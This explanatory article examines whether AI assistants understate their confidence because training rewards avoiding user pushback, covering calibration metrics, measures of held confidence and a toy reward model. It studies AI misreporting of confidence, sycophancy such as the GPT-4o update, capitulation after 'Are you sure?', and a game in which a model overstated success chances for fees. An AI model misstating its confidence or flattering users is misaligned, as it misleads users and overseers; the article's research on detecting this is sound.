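# Do AI assistants understate their confidence because they expect users to push back?

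## What is strategic hedging in an assistant's stated confidence?

When AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer a question, their wording also gives some indication of how far to trust the answer. "The first Tour de France took place in 1903" and "I think it was 1903, but I may be wrong" give the same year, but the second expresses less confidence. "I think" and "I may be wrong" are hedges, phrases that weaken a claim.

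Strategic hedging is a possible fault in how assistants state their confidence. An assistant hedges strategically if it states less confidence than it has, does this more when the user seems likely to object, and learned to do so because training rewarded it. Users normally take a hedge as information about the answer. If it instead reflects how they are likely to react, they will needlessly discount good answers.

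### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers start with a base model, a neural network trained only to predict text. Such a model continues a question instead of answering it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

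Two further stages produce the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and train it to respond in the same way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes this as the stage at which a model learns to recognise instructions. Preference training follows. Annotators rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers use thousands of these rankings to build a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer. Then comes a loop that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out plainly: the model writes responses, the company rates them against its reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the assistant directly from the comparisons.)

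The winning response in a comparison need not be correct. As Lambert points out, it only has to beat the alternatives, and sometimes all the responses are right or all are wrong. If two responses both give 1903, the annotator can only choose based on how they are written, including how firmly each states the answer.

Conversational feedback is a broad term for judgments of this kind about an assistant's turns in a dialogue. Paid annotators supply much of it by chatting with a model and picking between candidate replies, normally judging only the last turn of the conversation. Ordinary users supply more through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from those clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model, along with several other changes. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it fitted its answers to what users believed or wanted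 at the expense of accuracy, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In a newer source of feedback, a second language model plays the user, and the assistant is rewarded based on the simulated conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, built from real ChatGPT logs. Before each of its messages, the simulator writes a private rating of the assistant from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small assistant to maximise the average rating across turns. Pushback, meaning a message that doubts or rejects the assistant's answer, is a regular part of such conversations. In the logs, about 14% of users' follow-up turns were critiques, a label that covers pushback, corrections and complaints,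 and about 1% were praise. Naous and colleagues cite 44% for coding sessions, but that figure also counts interruptions.

These sources differ in how much of a conversation the reward covers. In the usual set-up, the assistant writes one reply and is trained only on feedback on that reply. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh et al., 2026) uses this set-up as a point of comparison. A reward averaged over several turns also covers whatever follows an objection.

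### Stated confidence, held confidence and the gap between them

Stated confidence is how sure the assistant says it is, in words or as a number. Words must be converted to numbers before they can be used in calculations. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded. The survey's worked examples put "I believe" at 60 out of 100 and "It might have been" at 30. A scoring prompt they borrowed from earlier work gives higher scores, with 0.8 for "I think" and 0.6 for a sentence containing "not really sure", "I think" and "may be". Readers also differ, and Tao and colleagues accept both 30% and 70% as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". For this reason, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, represent a hedge as a spread of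 perceived probabilities. For "I think it was 1903, but I may be wrong", 0.6 is a fair central value.

Held confidence is how likely the model's answer is, judging by its internal or behavioural signals rather than the confidence it states. Researchers can measure it, for example, by the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, or by how often it gives the same answer when asked afresh. These measures can disagree, so a figure for held confidence is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four confidence signals through the same dialogues and found that on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the stated number fell as the user kept talking, while the probability of the answer's words often rose. In the Tour de France example, the model answers 1903 in nine out of ten fresh attempts, so its held confidence measured by repeated asking is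 0.9.

The confidence gap is stated confidence minus held confidence, so a negative gap means understatement. Here the assistant states 0.6 but holds 0.9, which gives a gap of −0.3. If a reader takes the hedge to mean 0.7, the gap is still −0.2. A gap of zero is roughly what *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), following earlier work, calls "faithful uncertainty".

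There is no particular reason to expect a model's stated confidence to match its internal confidence by default, and a gap can exist without anyone having rewarded it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats confidence expressed in words as separate from internal confidence, with its own patterns. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will later stand by an answer than of whether the answer is right.

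### Calibration, worked through on ten answers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: answers that a model gives at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Researchers commonly score it in two ways. The Brier score takes each answer's stated confidence $p_i$, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all $n$ answers:

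$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then average those differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Lower is better on both scores.

Suppose the model answers ten questions like the one about the Tour, has an internal confidence of 0.9 in each answer, and gets nine right. If it states 0.9 for each, every right answer has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the wrong one has 0.9² = 0.81. The Brier score is the average, (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. All ten answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so the expected calibration error is 0. If the model instead adds "I think, but I may be wrong" to all ten, and readers take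 that as 0.6, the squared error is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for the wrong one. The Brier score doubles to 0.18 and the expected calibration error rises to 0.3.

| Stated on all ten answers | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

If the right confidence is 0.9, stating 0.8 and stating 1.0 get the same score, although the first is too low and the second too high. Squaring the error and taking its absolute value both discard its sign, so neither score alone can reveal a hedge.

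Averaging can also hide understated confidence. If a model states 0.7 confidence on each of ten answers and gets seven right, its calibration error is 0. But five of those questions may come from an easy topic where it is always right, and five from a hard topic where it is right two times in five. The model has then understated its confidence by 0.3 on the easy topic and overstated it by 0.3 on the hard one. The Brier score, which is calculated answer by answer, does reflect these errors. It is 0.21 for this model, which is worse than the 0.12 for a model that states 1.0 on the easy topic and 0.4 on the hard one.

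The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that stating your actual belief gives the best expected score. Someone who thinks a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true and states $q$ expects a penalty of $0.9(1-q)^2 + 0.1q^2$, which simplifies to $0.09 + (q-0.9)^2$ and is smallest at $q = 0.9$. Thumbs-up ratings from users don't guarantee that stating your actual belief gives the best expected rating.

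Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, while the confidence gap is its stated confidence minus the confidence it holds. A model that holds 0.6, states 0.6 and is right nine times in ten is badly calibrated because the confidence it holds is too low, but it has no gap. A model that holds 0.9, states 0.6 and is right six times in ten has a gap of −0.3, but its stated confidence is well calibrated, so the understatement helps the reader. Poor calibration alone therefore cannot show that an assistant is stating less confidence than it holds.

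### Three conditions

Strategic hedging requires all of the following:

- Understatement: the confidence gap is negative, on a named measure of held confidence.
- Sensitivity to pushback: the gap grows when the user is more likely to object.
- Reward: the model learned this pattern because training rewarded it.

A model might be asked the Tour question in two conversations. In one, the user has been friendly, and the model answers that it was very probably 1903, which readers take as 0.9. In the other, the user has disputed two earlier answers on unrelated subjects, and the model answers "I think it was 1903, but I may be wrong", which readers take as 0.6. When asked repeatedly, the model answers 1903 nine times in ten in both conversations, so its held confidence is 0.9 in each. Stated confidence minus held confidence is therefore 0 in the first conversation and −0.3 in the second, so the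 model shows both understatement and sensitivity to pushback. The origin of the habit is unknown. People write more guardedly to argumentative correspondents, and a base model could have learned this from their text before anyone rewarded it.

Some similar behaviours are not strategic hedging. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer understates its confidence, but it does so regardless of the user. A model that is 0.9 confident and lowers its stated confidence from 1.0 to 0.95 when the user turns hostile is responding to pushback, but it still overstates its confidence.

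Overstated confidence is the more familiar problem. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found in its experiments that about 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, and only 11% of right answers had one. Understatement is most likely to be found among those hedged right answers, but some of their hedges must reflect real uncertainty, since a model can be right while unsure. Hedged answers were also wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), so the hedges did carry information.

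Hedging is "strategic" in this sense if it increases the model's reward, whether or not the model foresees an argument and decides to avoid it. The training loop that OpenAI describes makes higher-rated responses more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. If hedged answers to contentious questions were rated higher, they would become more common even if the model never planned to hedge.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) takes a similar view of misreported confidence. It models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, and stresses that such an objective "need not be malicious or explicitly designed". In an experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success, so any misreport came from the incentives rather than ignorance. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably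 fail according to the figures it was given. Incentives can evidently move stated confidence away from what a model has reason to believe, in this case mostly upwards, because users delegate to confident agents. The result bears on strategic hedging only by analogy, because no user in the game argues back and the incentive came from the game rather than the model's training.

### Hedging in advance and giving way afterwards

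Suppose a different model answers the Tour question with "1903", without hedging, then apologises and offers 1904 when the user asks "Are you sure?" This is capitulation, which means dropping a stated answer after pushback that gives no good reason to drop it. "Are you sure?" is a bare challenge because it offers neither a reason nor another answer, whereas "Wasn't it 1905?" would be a named alternative.

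Assistants' tendency to give in to pushback is well documented. Tran cites the FlipFlop experiment of Laban and colleagues, in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In Tran's own dialogues, challenges that offered no alternative answer also made models waver on correct answers, and almost never led them to correct wrong ones.

A model that gives in when users object does not necessarily hedge in advance. The model that said "1903" had 0.9 confidence in its first answer and stated it without a hedge, so it did not understate its confidence. Its failure came after the user objected. To hedge strategically, it would have to predict an objection from cues such as the topic or the user's tone, and its training would have to have favoured softer wording in first answers. Rewarding a model for agreeing after a user complains does not by itself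 favour such wording. The two habits might even work against each other, since a model that can easily back down later has less to lose by starting out firm.

The difference shows up in the wording as well. *Who Flips?* (2026) uses separate word lists for the two behaviours, with "perhaps" and "might" under hedging and "you are right" and "I stand corrected" under capitulation. (The hedging list also includes "but" and "while", so a count based on it is a rough guide to style and no measure of confidence.)

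Strategic hedging and capitulation could still have a common cause. If annotators favour agreeable replies in general, their comparisons could teach a model both to soften its first answer and to abandon it later. Strategic hedging is therefore worth looking for in models that capitulate. To find it, researchers would need to measure stated and held confidence in the first answer, before any objection, across users who differ in how likely they are to object. Counting how many answers change after "Are you sure?" does not measure either kind of confidence.

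## How can anyone tell how confident a model is?

Researchers have four main ways of estimating a model's held confidence. Each gives a number between 0 and 1 to compare with the model's stated confidence. These numbers can differ enough that a model appears to understate its confidence by one method and overstate it by another.

### Four measures of held confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" just before the model names its choice. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities, so that an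 answer does not score lower just because it is long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is the cube root of their product, about 0.71.

Raw token probabilities tend to be too extreme, so researchers often rescale them. They divide the log-probabilities by a constant $T$, the temperature, and convert the results back into probabilities. They choose $T$ so that the rescaled probabilities match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. In Kumaran's study of stated confidence, the best value of $T$ ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. With two options and $T = 4$, a raw probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.76.

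Rescaling can change whether the confidence gap shows an assistant understating or overstating its confidence. If the raw probability is 0.99 and the rescaled one is 0.76, an assistant that states 0.85 understates its confidence by 0.14 on the raw figure and overstates it by 0.09 on the rescaled one. Because rescaling fits the probabilities to accuracy, it also makes the average gap roughly the difference between stated confidence and accuracy, which is a measure of calibration. Rescaled probabilities still show which answers a model favours more strongly, but they are a poor guide to whether its own confidence is too high or too low overall.

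Token probability has other limits. It applies to one exact wording, so the probability of a single answer can be split between "1903" and "in 1903". Models that reason at length before answering have usually reached their answer by the end of the reasoning, so the probability of the stated answer is close to 1 even when the reasoning was shaky. Many companies also do not release these probabilities.

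Researchers can measure agreement across repeated samples using only the model's answers. They ask the same question in fresh conversations, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The 0.9 in the Tour de France example came from this method. A handful of repeats is not enough, because a model that answers 1903 nine times in ten has a 59% chance of giving that answer five times in a row. Five matching answers therefore cannot distinguish 0.9 from 0.99. Some models' answers also hardly vary. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of next-day asset returns, and 95% of the answers were identical across five repeats. Perfect agreement may reflect strong evidence or a misconception that the model repeats every time.

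Researchers can also show the model a question with its own proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. The probability that the model assigns to the token "True" is called P(True), a measure Kim and Kang trace to work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. P(True) is closely related to stated confidence, since both come from asking the model to assess an answer. If training taught a model to understate its confidence, it could also lower P(True), in which case P(True) would not reveal the understatement.

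A model's assessment of an answer can also change with the answer's wording. Kim and Kang asked models to state the probability that a supplied answer was correct. On trivia questions, replacing one correct form of an answer with the dataset's standard form raised that probability by 0.11. Across all their datasets, models rated correct answers only 0.06 higher than another model's plausible wrong answers. P(True) may have the same weakness because it is a similar test.

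The remaining measure uses the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers record the activations for many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. The probe can then estimate the probability that a new answer is right. This makes it attractive for detecting understatement, because its estimate doesn't depend on the model's wording. But Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the labels bring in outside information, which makes it hard to interpret a probe's output as the model's belief. The network may contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't affect what the model does.

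### The same answer can have very different token probabilities

Even a single measure can give conflicting results. Kim and Kang tested five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. The researchers kept both fixed and measured the answer's token probability, varying only the text before the answer. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

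A stated confidence of 0.6 is an overstatement of 0.45 measured against one of these averages and an understatement of 0.13 measured against the other, although the answer and the stated confidence are the same in both cases.

The prompt also affected how answers ranked by score. A common measure of such rankings is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70. So which signal looked better depended on the prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction rather than from where in the text the answer began.

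Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. They recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer if the model is scoring its own answers, and publishing that prompt in full. This helps, but it does not solve the problem for research on strategic hedging, which has to compare conversations with friendly and argumentative users. The text before the answer differs between these conversations, and that difference alone might change the token probability.

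### What stated confidence tracks

Stated confidence also needs scrutiny, because Kumaran found that it predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The experiment had two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate query, using either ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentioned the option of withholding an answer. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit, in which case a fictitious user would receive the answer, or to abstain by replying "I don't know".

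Four models did this without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, in a multiple-choice version, and science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. For each confidence signal, Kumaran calculated a "decision–truth gap":

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The abstention term measures how well the signal separates the answers that the model commits to from those it withholds. The correctness term measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o's numerical ratings on SimpleQA, these were 0.84 and 0.60, so the decision–truth gap was +0.24. (This is a difference in predictive power, and should not be confused with the confidence gap.)

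| Dataset and model | Labelled rating | Numerical rating | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
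| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The gaps for labelled ratings range from +0.05 to +0.26. Those for rescaled token probabilities are mostly near zero, with a median of about +0.02, but Gemma 3 and GPT-4o are clear exceptions on SimpleQA. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks, and the gap for labelled ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The result did not depend on the advice in the phase-two prompt that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that advice, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the difference between stated confidence and token probability remained.

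A positive decision–truth gap can arise even if stated confidence is only a rough estimate of correctness. If the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a cut-off, the estimate will predict abstention very well, because it determines it, and will predict correctness less well. Kumaran therefore fitted a line predicting stated confidence from token probability and kept the residual, which is the difference between the stated confidence and the line's prediction. For labelled ratings, the residual still predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset (median AUROC 0.64), but it was no better than chance at identifying right answers (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, what remained still identified right answers (median AUROC 0.69).

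Kumaran takes the residual in stated confidence to be a readiness to commit, separate from any estimate of correctness. But the residual could also arise if a model has a mistaken sense of which of its answers are right, and uses it both to rate an answer and to decide whether to commit. The residual would then predict commitment but not correctness, and the rating would be an accurate report of a poor estimate. The analysis rules out noise that affects only the rating, but it does not distinguish readiness to commit from an error that the rating and the decision share.

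Token probability explained only 2% to 16% of the variation in labelled ratings, so the two signals are only loosely related. If researchers subtracted one from the other for each question, much of the resulting gap would reflect this weak relationship.

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations immediately after the answer, before the choice between committing and abstaining appeared in its context. A probe predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

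Kumaran also tested for cause and effect by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its activations as it runs. To build the pattern, Kumaran took the average activations from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, subtracted the average from the 100 with the lowest, and removed the component shared with token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence on 200 other questions made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because it withheld only about 15% of its answers without steering. Something specific to stated confidence therefore influences whether Gemma 4 abstains. It is not the only influence, because steering with a pattern built from token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

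If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to stand behind an answer, strategic hedging could happen when a model expects an argument. The model might be less ready to commit and so state lower confidence, even though its evidence has not changed. Kumaran's experiment does not show this happening, because the fictitious user never objects and the design does not vary how likely an objection is. The decision–truth gap also cannot reveal understatement, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that lowered all its ratings by the same amount would have the same gap. Some of the ratings were plainly too high. Over 98% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, but it got only about half the questions right.

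The role of training is also unclear. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may reinforce signals that regulate a model's caution without tying those signals closely to whether its answers are correct, but did not test this.

### Does held confidence affect what a model does?

A measure of held confidence is more convincing if the thing it measures affects the model's behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence does affect behaviour. Given the option to abstain, GPT-4o skipped 57% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% on the full set. Its token probabilities from an earlier run without that option were a much better predictor of which questions it would skip than the questions' difficulty was.

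The causal evidence comes from steering Gemma 3. The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. However, the method nearly guarantees some of this effect. The researchers built the steering pattern by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option with cases where the two were nearly level, so the pattern contains information about abstaining as well as about confidence.

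Kumaran and colleagues distinguish between how a model forms its confidence and the policy it uses to turn that confidence into a decision. When instructed to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. At a confidence of 80%, it abstained about half the time even when the threshold was only 46%. Strategic hedging would similarly leave the model's confidence intact but distort how the model expresses it in words.

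That step may happen at an identifiable place in the network. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), an earlier paper by Kumaran and others, models including Gemma 3 27B form a confidence signal as they answer, store it at the first position after the answer, and retrieve it when a prompt asks for a rating. In principle, researchers could look for a hedge that appears after the signal is stored. But the stored signal is not a pure measure of belief either, because the activations that predicted commitment much better than correctness came from this same position.

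### Is there a single held confidence to understate?

A model may have no single level of confidence in an answer, only different outputs for different prompts. If so, it has no definite confidence to understate. The weak relationship between stated confidence and token probability supports this objection, as does Tran's finding that confidence signals can diverge during a dialogue.

Models' stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share price will rise and a 50% chance that it will not, someone could sell it a pair of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a pair a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* uses the profit from such bets to measure how incoherent a model's probabilities are, and finds that the result depends on how the prompt asks for them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language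 Models* (2026) proposes related tests of whether a model's confidence levels in its own answers could all come from a single set of probabilities. For example, a model should never be more confident that it has both steps of a problem right than that it has the first right.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people fail tests like these too, and we still find it useful to talk about what people believe. Their own standard is therefore more forgiving. A model meets it if one number per case can predict how the model responds to many different prompts. The cases were whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts to get probabilities or decisions, including bets, from the model. They inferred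 a degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

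This is good evidence that strong models have something worth calling a degree of belief, at least about events like these, but weaker evidence that they state it at the right level. Smolin and Wilder used the stated probabilities to set the scale of the inferred beliefs, so if a model always stated probabilities 0.1 too low, its inferred beliefs would also be 0.1 too low. The understatement would show up in its decisions instead. If the prompt told the model to act whenever the probability was above 33%, it would start acting at a stated probability of about 23%. Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds of three models, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, followed its instructions most closely. That makes a large confidence gap unlikely in these tasks, although none of them involved a user who might object.

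Yamin and colleagues look for understatement in another way, by testing whether models' stated probabilities leave out information the models have. If a stated probability reflects all the information a model has about whether a patient has a condition, the model's separate decision about the diagnosis should not help predict whether the patient has it. In four medical tasks, adding the decisions to the stated probabilities reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out relatively little. But a model could pass this test while lowering every probability by the same amount, since the probabilities would still be as informative as before. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

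Held confidence is better understood as belonging to a model at a particular point in a conversation than to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. This is a particular problem for repeated sampling, because each new attempt may follow a line of reasoning that the original answer never used.

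A model can state less confidence than its other behaviour supports, even though the objection is right that no fixed number lies behind every output. The objection is a serious one for weaker models. It is also hard to show that the shortfall is not an artefact of one measure.

### Requiring several measures to agree

It is reasonable to claim a confidence gap only when several measures of held confidence show a gap in the same direction. To call the gap strategic hedging, the measures should also all show that it grows when the user seems more likely to object.

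The model in the earlier example states 0.9 confidence in the answer 1903 to a friendly user and 0.6 to an argumentative one. If its token probability, agreement across samples and P(True) all stay near 0.9 with the argumentative user, it is fair to say that the model understates its confidence to that user. If P(True) also falls to 0.6, the case is unclear, because the user's manner may have actually lowered the model's confidence, or training may have taught the model to rate its own answers lower.

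This rule will miss some real hedging, because training can distort more than one measure at once. Token probability and repeated sampling both depend on the probabilities the model uses to generate its answers, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between either one and a probe or a decision with stated stakes.

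## When would hedging in advance be rewarded?

A confidence gap counts as strategic hedging only if training rewarded it, even if several measures confirm the gap and it widens with argumentative users. A simple mathematical model illustrates what such a reward would have to look like. Its numbers are chosen for convenience and are not estimates for any real assistant.

### A small model of the incentive

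Suppose an assistant believes its answer with probability $p$ and states confidence $c$. Its average reward is

$$R(c) = -(c-p)^2 + ac - qkc$$

The squared term penalises any difference between stated and held confidence. The Brier score would have this effect if the assistant's held confidence is well calibrated. In the next term, $a$ is how much raters prefer assurance, so firmer answers score a little higher. In the last term, $q$ is the chance of pushback and $k$ is the penalty per unit of stated confidence when the user pushes back. An assistant then loses $0.9k$ if it stated 0.9 and $0.6k$ if it stated 0.6.

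The slope of the reward is $-2(c-p) + a - qk$. Setting it to zero gives the stated confidence that earns the most:

$$c^* = p + \frac{a - qk}{2}$$

Take the Tour de France question again, with $p = 0.90$, and let $a = 0.10$ and $k = 0.60$.

| Chance of pushback ($q$) | Expected cost ($qk$) | Best stated confidence ($c^*$) | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
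| Any, if reward ignores later turns | 0 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Understatement is rewarded only if $qk$ is greater than $a$, which here means a chance of pushback $q$ above about 17%. Below that, a higher chance of pushback still lowers the best stated confidence, but not enough to make it an understatement. For example, if $q$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the best stated confidence falls from 0.935 to 0.905, which is still too high.

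Real rates of pushback could fall on either side of this threshold. Critiques made up about 14% of follow-ups in Naous and colleagues' ChatGPT logs, just below it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort user messages from WildChat, another large collection of ChatGPT conversations. They found 26.5% were new attempts at the same request with feedback, or 36% excluding opening requests. That category is much broader than pushback, because it includes people who are only clarifying what they want.

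The model's most important assumption is that an objection brings a larger penalty after a firm answer than after a hedged one. If the penalty is the same either way, it does not affect the best choice of $c$, unless firm answers also attract more objections. The size of $k$ also depends on what the assistant does after the objection, and is small if a quick apology satisfies users. It could even be negative, because a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1903, but I may be wrong" can prompt the user to ask whether the assistant is sure.

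### Rewards that stop at the current reply

If the reward covers only the reply the assistant has just written, the user has not yet had a chance to object, so the $k$ term drops out and the best stated confidence is 0.95. Raters might prefer caution, which would make $a$ negative. With $a = -0.10$, the assistant would state 0.85, but it would do so whether the user was friendly or argumentative.

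This kind of reward is common. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) write in *CollabLLM* that developers typically train language models on next-turn rewards, and *DIAL* (2025) also says that reinforcement learning from human feedback is generally limited to single replies. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from training an open-weight model for open-ended conversation. The company cut each conversation down to the user's first message, and a judge model then compared Beam's reply with a fixed reference reply on nine attributes, including whether it expressed confidence or uncertainty appropriately. No user responded to Beam's replies, so this stage could not have taught it to hedge through actual objections.

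### How a later objection could shape the first answer

Training could most directly reward hedging in advance by scoring the whole dialogue. Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue after it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user for up to a set number of further turns, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. With no further turns, the method rewards only the current reply. Training this way changed how the assistant behaved early in conversations. On a document-editing task, a judge model's rating of how well it engaged the user rose from 0.46 to 0.92 as it learned to ask about things like tone before writing.

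It is less clear that this reward would encourage hedging. The score combines task success, a length penalty and the judge's rating of engagement, with no specific penalty for an objection. An argument would lengthen the conversation, but so would a hedge that prompts the user to ask for confirmation. *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains an assistant on complete conversations with a simulated user, but bases the reward on the task, so an objection matters only if it affects whether the task succeeds. The reward that Naous and colleagues used is closer to the $k$ term, because it averages a simulated user's private ratings across turns, and a user who has just disputed a firm answer may well give a low rating.

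A single rating at the end of the conversation could have a similar effect. It does not identify which turn was at fault, so an argument in the third turn can count against the first answer. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, trained one model to teach a simulated student using preferences between entire conversations, and another using preferences between individual replies. A language model judge preferred the conversations of the model trained on entire conversations 82% of the time at 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time at 770 million. Because the judge was not human, the experiment does not show how people rate a conversation after an argument.

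Raters can also consider how the conversation might continue. In their single-reply comparison, Lang and colleagues asked the judge to rate each reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation, which they describe as a prevalent instruction for human raters. The rater's guess about pushback then replaces $q$. If raters expect an objection 40% of the time, the best stated confidence is 0.83 even if no user objects during training. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent one step at a time but deliberately adds to the reward an overseer's estimate of how much each step improves future prospects. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulated future before they rate the reply. Both methods have other aims, and whether they would encourage hedging depends on what the overseer or the simulation predicts.

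### Learning from the user's next message

Some newer methods train on what the user writes next, which gives an objection a much shorter path back to the first answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in a reply with the probability that the same model gives it after seeing the user's response. For a conversation $x$, a reply made up of tokens $y_i$ and a next message $o$, the training signal for each token is

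$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far. Training makes tokens with a negative signal less likely.

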